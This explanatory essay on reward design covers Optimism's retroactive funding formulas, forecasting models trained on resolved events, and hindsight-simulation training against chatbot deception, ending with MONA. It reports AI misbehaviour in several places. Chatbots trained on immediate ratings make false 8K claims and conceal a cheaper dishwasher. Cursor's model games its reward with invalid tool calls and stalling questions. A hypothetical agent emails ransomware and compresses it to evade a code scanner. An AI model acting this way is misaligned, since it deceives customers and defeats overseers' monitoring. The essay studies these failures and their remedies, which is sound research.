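Some badge holders had objected to the plan before the vote. In the discussion under Optimism's *Season 7*, joanbp argued that rewarding all activity, whatever its purpose, was irresponsible without a human check for harm. Another badge holder, kaereste, thought a popularity contest made sense for programming tools, because developers know which ones they rely on and the measurable differences may not be the important ones. Cervone replied that the first month's formula would probably look naive by the sixth month, but that they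 would learn more by trying it than by debating it. He added that the budget was capped.

Open Source Observer's *S7* explains how the formulas work. To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 transactions, 420 user addresses and ten days of activity over the previous 180 days. Goldilocks then used four metrics: transactions, fees, the value of assets users had deposited, and the number of active users with accounts on Farcaster, a social network. When a transaction involved several projects, the one the user called directly received half the credit and the others shared the rest.

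A project might have 10,000 transactions last month and 15,000 this month. The formula turns these into three figures. Adoption is this month's total, 15,000. Growth is the increase, 5,000, and would be zero if use had fallen. Retention is the lower of the two monthly totals, 10,000. The formula then rescales each figure so that the lowest project gets 0 and the highest gets 1. For this project, the results might be 0.15 for adoption, 0.25 for growth and 0.125 for retention.

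Optimism's *Retro Funding*, the public code for the calculations, gives each of the four metrics a weight of 0.25. Adoption and growth have weights of 0.20 each, and retention has 0.60. The project's transactions therefore produce three scores:

Adoption: 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0075

Growth: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0125

Retention: 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.01875

For simplicity, suppose the nine scores from the other three metrics repeat these values. The formula squares all twelve scores, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 0.0137. If the scores of all the projects add up to 1.37, this one receives 1% of the monthly budget of 1,333,333 OP, or about 13,300 OP. No project could receive more than 5% of the budget, or about 66,700 OP, and the minimum payment was 200 OP.

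On the same scales, a project that instead fell from 15,000 transactions to 10,000 would score the same on retention, lower on adoption and zero on growth. It would receive about 10,900 OP. That is only 18% less than the first project, despite a third fewer transactions this month, because retention is weighted so heavily.

The squaring step favours uneven performance, although Open Source Observer describes it as favouring balanced performance. A project with two scores of 0.1 comes out at 0.1, while one with scores of 0.2 and 0 comes out at 0.14. *Enhancing the Goldilocks Algorithm for Optimism Retro-Funding*, by thechriscen, criticises the weights. It argues that deposits counted for no more than Farcaster users, even though attracting deposits was Optimism's main goal for the season, and that the emphasis on retention favoured established projects over new ones.

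Programming tools needed a different method, because a tool may have no transactions of its own. Cervone explains in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* that the winning formula, Arcturus, used a map of which applications depended on which tools. Each application started with a score based on its economic activity, and part of that score went to the tools it used. A tool could therefore score well by supporting many applications or a few important ones.

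Optimism kept the formulas after Season 7 but stopped asking badge holders to choose them. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that the choice had proved too abstract, and that many voters had picked the formula that paid their favourite projects the most, which brought back the problems of voting on projects. Frequent changes would also have made payments less predictable, and builders strongly preferred regular monthly rewards. Open Source Observer would maintain the formulas, while badge holders kept their vote on each programme's budget and scope.

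### What people and data do well

After the first five rounds, OSO concluded that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. The fifth round fits this conclusion, since its experts agreed on the best projects but disagreed about the amounts. Data can cover every project if what matters can be counted, but they miss qualities that an expert would recognise.

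OSO's answer was to have a formula propose the payments and specialists correct them, for instance by raising the reward for a new project whose numbers are still small. Over time, the designers adjust the formula to bring it closer to the specialists' judgements. OSO compares this to RLHF, except that people can read the formula and see why a project received what it did. It also found that voters often discover what they want only when they see the results, which is a reason to run many small rounds instead of one large one.

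Matching the specialists' judgements would not show that the specialists were right or that the payments had led anyone to build something useful. OSO acknowledged that after five rounds it still had no data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes.

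## Training language models on outcomes once they are known

Retroactive funders cannot easily check whether their rewards lead anyone to do better work. AI researchers can test this directly when the work is forecasting. They reward a language model for forecasts that proved accurate, then check whether it does better on new questions.

Developers already train models on mathematics and programming because a computer can mark the answers immediately. Turtel and colleagues extend this kind of training to events such as elections and court cases, whose results become public anyway and can be used as labels.

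A real outcome also contains information that no early judge had. Suppose a forecaster and a judge read the same newspapers in June, and both overrate a minister's chances of surviving a scandal. The judge will give high marks to a forecast that shares its mistake. By September the minister has either resigned or not, and the label depends on that rather than on the judge's opinion in June.

### From frozen news to a reward

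The events in *Future-as-Label* had already happened when training began, but all of them came after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorised the results. The method has six steps:

1. The system freezes a collection of news articles at a time t, leaving out any without a clear publication date.
2. Using only those articles, it writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve days or weeks after t.
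3. The model in training, known as the predictor, reads the dated material and reasons its way to a probability. It makes four separate attempts.
4. A second model, the resolver, looks up what happened in later news. If it can't tell with high confidence, the system drops the question.
5. The system scores all four probabilities against the outcome.
6. An algorithm adjusts the predictor so that the reasoning behind the better forecasts becomes more likely, and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

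The resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes before training started. It has no access to the forecasts and does not change during training, so the predictor can't learn to influence its judgments. Its occasional mistakes mostly add noise, but a consistent mistake would do more harm. For example, if the resolver always treated an announced merger as a completed one, the predictor would learn to forecast announcements.

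The reward is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a forecast p, that is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. The best possible score is 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average score of the four attempts from each one, which gives the group-relative advantage. Here are the figures for forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2:

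| Forecast | Score if it happened | Advantage | Score if it did not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | +0.586 | −2.303 | −1.197 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | +0.334 | −1.204 | −0.098 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.002 | −0.693 | +0.413 |
| 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.918 | −0.223 | +0.883 |
| Average | −0.691 | | −1.106 | |

Subtracting the average score adjusts for the question's difficulty. A surprising result gives all four attempts poor scores, but only the differences between them affect the training. The update applies to all the reasoning in an attempt, although only the final number was scored.

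The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true belief. Exaggerating the chance of an event improves the score if the event happens, but lowers the score on average because the penalty is larger if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.611 on average, while 0.9 scores −0.765 and 0.5 scores −0.693.

The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

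### Better forecasts from a smaller model

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on later questions, 500 from the same automated process and 293 written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Besides the Brier score, they measured calibration error, which compares the model's probabilities with how often the events happened. If events the model rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the error for that group is 0.20.

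| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, no forecasting training | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training halved the calibration error on Metaculus, and the trained model outperformed one with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model barely helped, so the gain did not come from averaging out random variation.

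However, the starting Brier score of 0.247 was hardly better than answering 50% to everything, and a model can improve on that without learning much about the world. If only a fifth of questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who always answers 20% scores 0.16. Neither the larger model nor the repeated forecasts show how much of the improvement came from learning something this simple.

In a study at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, Jeen, Aitchison and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*). They scored forecasts on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the rate of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training, already well above the constant forecast,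 and 45.8 afterwards, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

Mantic's search agents had collected research on each question before training began. Without this research and some forecasting tools, the model gained only about three points and never reached the better-equipped version's starting level. Jeen and colleagues also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. They suggest that this is because the Brier score can never be worse than 1, whereas the log score falls to −6.9 if a model gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens.

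### Lessons from a prediction market

The forerunner of these studies was *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, and later added about 100,000 generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while betting was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date.

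The trained model made seven forecasts for each of 1,265 later questions. Combined, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. Polymarket's prices did much better, at 0.151.

Even so, in a simulation where the model placed one small bet against those prices on every question, it gained $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model apparently had some information that the price did not reflect. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. The simulation assumed that the model could always trade within a cent of the last price, which may not be possible in a market with few traders.

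The 2025 experiments showed that a model can learn to be overconfident, even with a good scoring rule, if each advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in the standard version of the algorithm. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes one forecast of 90% and another of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast is worse by 0.19, so on average the 90% forecast is better. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small wins and the large loss the same size. The 100% forecast then comes out ahead nine times out of ten, so training favors it.

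With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. The model gave a probability of exactly zero that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with President Macron. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. For the larger training run, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, non-English text and missing explanations, so part of the reward depended on an automatic judge's rating of the writing rather than on the outcome.

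Other researchers have since broadened the range of questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generate open-ended questions from daily news. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, start with the risks that American companies describe in official filings and use later filings to label which ones occurred. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) pairs news reports with monthly measures of disruption calculated from trade data.

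### Replaying old events or waiting for new ones

Replaying resolved events lets researchers fit months of outcomes into one training run, but it can also reveal the answers. Suppose a set of resolved questions compiled in June includes "Will the minister resign by December?" The question could only have resolved early if the minister had resigned, so a model could learn to answer "yes" whenever the deadline is far away. For their Polymarket test, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. They also used another model to look for headlines with the wrong date. During training they showed each question only once, because a model that saw the questions again simply learned what had happened.

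A live system avoids these leaks because the answers don't exist yet. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues gather questions from 72 websites and keep 500 a day across different subjects. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once in each. The system stores these attempts and trains the model on them when the results come in the next evening. The reward is the negative Brier score. Since the searches are part of each attempt, training can also improve what the model looks for, whereas Mantic's model learned only to interpret research that other agents had collected.

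Han and colleagues trained three small models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. The later copies were generally more accurate and had better Brier scores and lower calibration errors. All three models also improved on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. Some of their scores were better than those of GPT-5.4 with web search. But that test had at most 50 questions a day, and eight days of training on overnight events is weak evidence about events that take months.

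On average, 36% of the questions had no usable result at the scheduled time, because a website was late or the organisers had postponed or cancelled the event. FutureWorld drops these questions permanently, even if the answer appears later. At that rate, 500 questions produce about 320 labels. Han and colleagues acknowledge this waste. Dropping questions could also bias the training if, for example, websites are quicker to report that something has happened than to confirm that it hasn't.

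A model trained on live questions can still copy other forecasters. FutureWorld lets the model visit Polymarket and similar sites, where it can read the current odds. A model that learned to find and repeat those odds would score well without getting better at forecasting events itself. Han and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from such copying.

### Grading the forecast before the event

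Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, would rather not wait for the outcome, because results can take months to arrive and badly reasoned forecasts often come true. They examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions and found that the attempts with faulty reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the others.

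They had another model grade each stage of the forecaster's research instead. The grader considered, for example, whether the sources were reliable and whether new evidence justified a change in the probability. Any stage with invented facts received −1. The grader did not know the outcome, so it marked the research without hindsight.

After this training, a 35-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market. Most of the improvement came before the grading began. A better note-keeping system reduced the score to 0.193, and training on examples of its use reduced it to 0.162. The results show that a model can learn to forecast from the grades of a judge that has no access to the outcomes. Chai and colleagues did not train a matching model on real outcomes, so they could not compare the two rewards.

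### When the model's choice affects the outcome

These models forecast events that they don't affect. A published forecast might change what people do, but these forecasts stayed inside the training system. This makes scoring much easier, because one temperature reading in Dallas can be used to check all four forecasts. Advice and actions are harder to score because they can affect the outcome. When a doctor chooses a treatment, the patient's record shows what followed, but not what would have happened with another treatment.

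Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, faced this problem in recommending treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, their system recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The outcome is known only at the end of the patient's stay in intensive care, so training the language model on it directly would mean dividing the credit for one result among all the treatment decisions.

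The language model learned to imitate doctors' choices, while a separate numerical model learned from patients' outcomes to estimate the long-term value of each treatment. The language model suggests several treatments, and the numerical model picks one. On the records of other patients, the estimated value of the system's choices was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' choices on the study's outcome scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This improvement is a prediction, because no patient received treatment on the system's advice.

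Advertisers have better records of the alternatives, because many test several texts with the same picture and audience. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) used these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which text will attract more clicks, then trained a language model to write ads that the reward model scored highly. A ten-week trial randomly assigned about 35,000 advertisers to this model or to one that imitated selected ads. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate. The paper used clicks as a proxy because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, so the trial doesn't show whether more people bought the products or were pleased with them.

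*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies a similar method to citations, which take years to accumulate. It trains a judge model to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, then rewards another model for research ideas that the judge rates highly. This avoids waiting for the new ideas to be cited. But the reward is again a prediction, and the second model could learn to produce ideas that merely resemble highly cited papers.

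Unlike a real business, a simulated one can repeat the same month with different decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) had a model buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler, whose customers order less in the weeks after a short delivery. The researchers restored a morning late in the quarter, let the model continue from it four times, and rewarded the attempts that beat the profit of an earlier run. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model was much steadier, withdrawing its protection against short deliveries once a quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training. Its average result improved by $1,489 a quarter, to a loss of $4,495, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be chance.

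Companies can also train an assistant on what its users do next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' responses into rewards and release an updated model as often as every five hours. Compared with the previous version, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit's survival is better evidence of its quality than a rating given on first sight, though faulty code can go unnoticed for months.

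Leaving out awkward cases did more harm in Cursor's training than in FutureWorld. Cursor's team originally left out attempts in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid commands when it was likely to fail. FutureWorld's model can't do this, because it can't delay a weather report and it receives the lowest possible reward for an invalid forecast. Cursor's model also began to ask unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, until the team changed the reward.

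Users' next actions are useful evidence only if the users can see how things turned out. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models retrained every night on attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Across 97 two-week runs of a shopping test, models generally ended up performing worse when a larger share of the attempts they trained on were failures (rank correlation −0.81). In a separate customer-service test, one judge accepted or rejected attempts based on the reactions of simulated customers, who could see the conversation but not the database showing whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the assistant.

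## Training language models on simulated outcomes

The customers who thanked an assistant for failed work could not see the database that showed the failure. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) gives the judge this kind of information before it gives a rating. Liang and colleagues at Princeton University presented an early version at a 2024 workshop, with a theoretical argument that delaying the feedback would help. But a real customer might take weeks to find out that a product doesn't do what the chatbot promised, so RLHS uses a world model to simulate the discovery.

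### Whose beliefs the rating reflects

A rating given straight after a conversation is partly a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about people who compare pieces of unfinished behaviour. They imagine how each piece will continue, so they may prefer one that has achieved nothing yet if it seems likely to end well. The paper keeps these early ratings but interprets them as judgements of how far the behaviour falls short of the best alternative.

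Liang and colleagues worry more about an adviser whose words change the forecast. They call the usual result of training on immediate ratings "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones.

Their definitions show where the chatbot's influence gets in. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as one in which a certain television has 8K resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility, meaning the discounted sum of rewards the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on what they now believe. Adding up over all the possible states gives two values:

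Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Expected hindsight value = Σ w(s) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the customer's probability for state s after talking to the chatbot, and w(s) is the world model's probability for s. The two formulas use the same preferences and discounting, and differ only in whose probabilities they use. The customer's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what they buy. In the foresight value it also affects the probabilities, so the chatbot can raise its score without improving the outcome. The designers can prevent this in the hindsight value by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

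Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the store's three sets, priced at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, are all 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that the $1,021 and $1,486 sets are 8K, and the customer buys the cheaper one. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly tells the customer that none of the sets is 8K, and the customer buys nothing.

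In the experiments, a suitable purchase counts as +1 when price doesn't matter, an unsuitable one as −1, and no purchase as 0. Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the $1,021 set is 8K, while the world model puts the chance at 2%:

| Chatbot's reply | What the customer does | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,021 set is 8K (false) | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
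| None of the sets is 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value would favour the false reply, and training on the hindsight value would favour the true one.

### One comparison, step by step

The chatbots in these experiments were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. Each training example took five steps:

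1. The chatbot received a table of three products with their features and prices. The customer received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios could also see the prices.
2. The customer talked to chatbots at two stores with the same products. After each conversation, they chose a product or decided not to buy.
3. The simulation revealed whether the purchase met the requirement.
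4. The customer chose the store with the more satisfactory service.
5. Training made replies like those in the preferred conversation more likely.

As a baseline, the researchers also trained chatbots on immediate feedback, which leaves out the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each model and set aside 1,000 of them to check the training. Generating the comparisons took more than two days of computing, and training usually took another day or two.

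The two main training algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO follows the usual RLHF process, in which a reward model scores new replies. DPO adjusts the chatbot using the stored comparisons, without a reward model.

In the third step, the customer receives either partial or full hindsight. Partial hindsight is limited information, such as whether the product they bought has the feature they needed. Full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle hindsight", is all the available information about the outcome, so the customer can also see what they missed.

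Liang and colleagues present a dishwasher example as a failure of partial hindsight, which can still reward a chatbot for concealing a better offer. The customer wants adjustable racks at the lowest price but can't see the prices. The chatbot's table lists two machines with adjustable racks, at $950 and $770, and a third at $584 whose racks it doesn't describe. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 machine met the requirement, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer would find that the racks do adjust and would have no reason to complain about spending $180 too much.

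Two methods with similar names learn from finished attempts without showing a judge what followed from them. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) trains a model on past answers together with the feedback on them. *Spinning Straw into Gold* relabels an agent's completed attempt with the goals it actually achieved, so a failure at one task becomes a demonstration of another.

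### Higher utility, lower ratings

The researchers tested the chatbots on 1,200 new scenarios. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. The full-hindsight figures come from Liang and colleagues' January 2025 version.

| Algorithm | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
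| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | +0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | +0.23 |

Under this scoring, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet their average rating was almost the highest possible. With PPO, the gap between rating and utility shrank from 1.68 under immediate feedback to 0.23 under partial hindsight and 0.07 under full hindsight. The advantage of full over partial hindsight is less certain because each utility figure has a margin of about ±0.03.

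Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO. This fits Goodhart's law, since PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those that the reward model scores highly, while DPO trains on a fixed set. A third algorithm, SimPO, had results close to DPO's: −0.49 with immediate feedback and +0.16 with partial hindsight. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern as the older model.

The improvement is large, but +0.18 is still a modest score, since a customer who always left without buying would average 0. Some scenarios contain no suitable product, so even perfect advice would average less than 1, and it is hard to tell how much higher the score could have gone.

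The effects also spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. They used a version in which the model chooses between one true answer and one false one. After training only on shopping conversations, the models trained with partial hindsight did better than the original models, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse. Rewarding false claims about televisions apparently made the models less truthful on other subjects.

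Liang and colleagues' 2026 version, published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses to the shopping task. It also adds the benchmarks HaluEval, which concerns invented information, and TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness. The paper reports that models trained with hindsight on a single task consistently did better than the alternatives on the benchmarks, and that the harm from ordinary RLHF persisted.

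### Real people and real delays

Simulated customers might react differently from real ones, so the researchers also recruited 200 people online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten used a version trained with DPO on partial hindsight.

Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

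| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly equal, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot, even though it was much more useful to participants. First ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with the utility participants received, while first ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot had no significant correlation with utility. The immediate-feedback chatbot made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, and the hindsight-trained chatbot made none.

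This study is the best evidence for RLHS, because people judged the chatbots and the researchers scored the purchases separately from the ratings. However, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants who asked the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The researchers treated all 200 participants as independent when they calculated a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, but the study effectively compares two chatbots on ten shopping problems. A different ten might have given a larger or smaller difference.

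The consequences were also mild. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and spent none of their own money on the products. They learned the outcome from a message on a screen, not from living with the wrong television for a year.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead collected later ratings in everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. The extension then looked for a related event, such as an email confirming a booking after a conversation about travel, and asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

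Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Participants changed their ratings most on trust and relevance, and most of the changes in trust were downward. They said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. This supports the idea that early ratings are too generous, but the evidence is slight. The sample was small, the change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities they rated. The extension also couldn't show that the chatbot's advice had led to the event. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't assume that the later rating is correct.

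### What the world model has to get right

Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that hindsight simulation can work even if it relies on the imperfect world model of the AI system being trained. The world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate them. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, which the chatbot can raise just by persuading the customer.

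However, training can exploit an error that the chatbot did nothing to cause. Suppose a world model always simulates a pleasant evening at restaurants with hundreds of online reviews, even when they are too noisy for the customer. A chatbot that recommended those restaurants would receive good hindsight ratings, so training would make it recommend them more often, including to real customers who would be unhappy there.

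A simulated outcome also contains no information that the world model lacked. When a language model forecasts tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, the real reading can correct its mistakes. But if one model both gives advice and simulates the results, it may repeat its mistakes in the simulation. For example, if it has learned from an outdated source that a certain television plays 3D films, it will recommend that television and then simulate a satisfied owner. RLHS can discourage a chatbot from making claims that conflict with the world model's information, but it can't correct that information.

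The shopping experiments barely test how well the method copes with a faulty simulation. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues describe the outcome shown to customers as "ground truth information" and report the same scores for partial hindsight as in the later version. Those scores therefore seem to show the value of accurate hindsight.

In the shopping task, a developer might not need hindsight, because the product table lists which televisions are 8K. A program could compare the chatbot's claims with the table and penalise the false ones. The 2025 experiments compare hindsight with immediate feedback, not with such a check, so they don't show whether the check would have worked equally well. Hindsight should have a clearer advantage when advice is true but unhelpful, for example when a chatbot recommends a television that has every feature the customer asked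 for but is too big for the room. In that case, the world model has to simulate a problem that no one listed in advance.

The judge can also be a weak point. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 people judging each one. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. Each scenario also had a clear right answer, which makes agreement easier.

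The choice of simulator and judge can also matter. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants learned from conversations with simulated users, and a separate model judged the results. Assistants trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge performed significantly better than those trained with a 3-billion-parameter one. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tried to make simulated users behave more like real ones. Ten rounds of feedback raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 6.10, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Neither paper tested whether better simulation leads to better outcomes for people who follow an assistant's advice.

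All the results for RLHS so far come from one group. Its later project, *Machine Bullshit*, reports that assistants show more disregard for the truth after RLHF and recommends hindsight simulation as a remedy. This adds to the group's case against immediate feedback, but it isn't an independent replication of RLHS.

The chatbots in the 2025 experiments were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more accurate, even if those models are not well aligned with human values. This is plausible for factual questions, because a stronger model should predict more of the consequences. But a stronger chatbot may also be more persuasive, which could influence the judge, who still reads the conversation before giving the hindsight rating. Experiments with such small models can't show which effect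 would be larger.

People also want different things from the same advice. The simulated customers had fixed requirements, so a television either suited them or didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest adding models of individual users' preferences, expertise and willingness to take risks. A student choosing an online course might care about the certificate, the teaching or the chance of a better job. A simulation can easily check whether the course offers a certificate. To judge the course's effect on her career, the world model would have to predict several years of her life. The group's mathematical bound covers only the error from ending a simulation too soon, not errors in the events it simulates.

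## The opposing view: reward the plan, not the result

Some AI researchers object to training on outcomes at all, because it pushes an AI towards whatever produces the rewarded results, including methods that its overseers would not understand or accept. They would refuse to train an AI adviser on the results of its advice to a student, even if a simulation could predict the student's career perfectly.

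*MONA* describes a hypothetical AI agent that learns to make money using a computer. The agent stumbles on the idea of emailing people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. Nobody anticipated this, but a routine scan of outgoing code catches it. If the developers then penalize every alarm but keep rewarding profit, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, making the crime harder to detect than it was before the penalty.

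Now suppose the agent's reward depends only on how useful each step looks to an overseer who doesn't see its result. Compressing the code earns nothing extra, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because it doesn't make the step look more useful.

### From approval to process

In 2014, the year he proposed impact certificates, Christiano also described approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example that such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to.

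Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, made a related case in 2022 for supervising how an AI system works instead of what it achieves. They note that engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They wanted AI systems that people can trust in the same way, because results often come too late to learn from. Developers can collect data on what happens in 30 minutes but not in 30 years. They also argued that a capable enough system may be able to corrupt the measurement of a result more easily than it can achieve the result.

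They also expected strong pressure to train on results. Once developers have a single measure of success, they can almost always improve it by training the whole system on it, even if they then no longer understand what the parts do.

The word "process" has caused some confusion. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes giving feedback on every step of a solution, which worked better than judging only the final result. But a model scored on each step can still learn to make early steps worse to get a higher total. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* reports that its writer needed a 7,000-word exchange of comments to work out which idea one advocate of process-based supervision had in mind.

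Scoring steps may also matter less for learning than people assumed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from scores for each step. The main remaining reasons to score steps are then safety and tasks whose results arrive too late.

### Two rewards for the same step

MONA, the method that a team at Google DeepMind published in 2025, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted and the overseer looks ahead. At any step, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA give the agent different quantities to maximise:

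Ordinary: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

MONA: r₀ + a₀

As before, r₀ is the reward for the first step, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, discounted by γ. The new term, a₀, is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the first step will help with the rest of the task. The next step receives r₁ + a₁, and none of that counts towards the first step.

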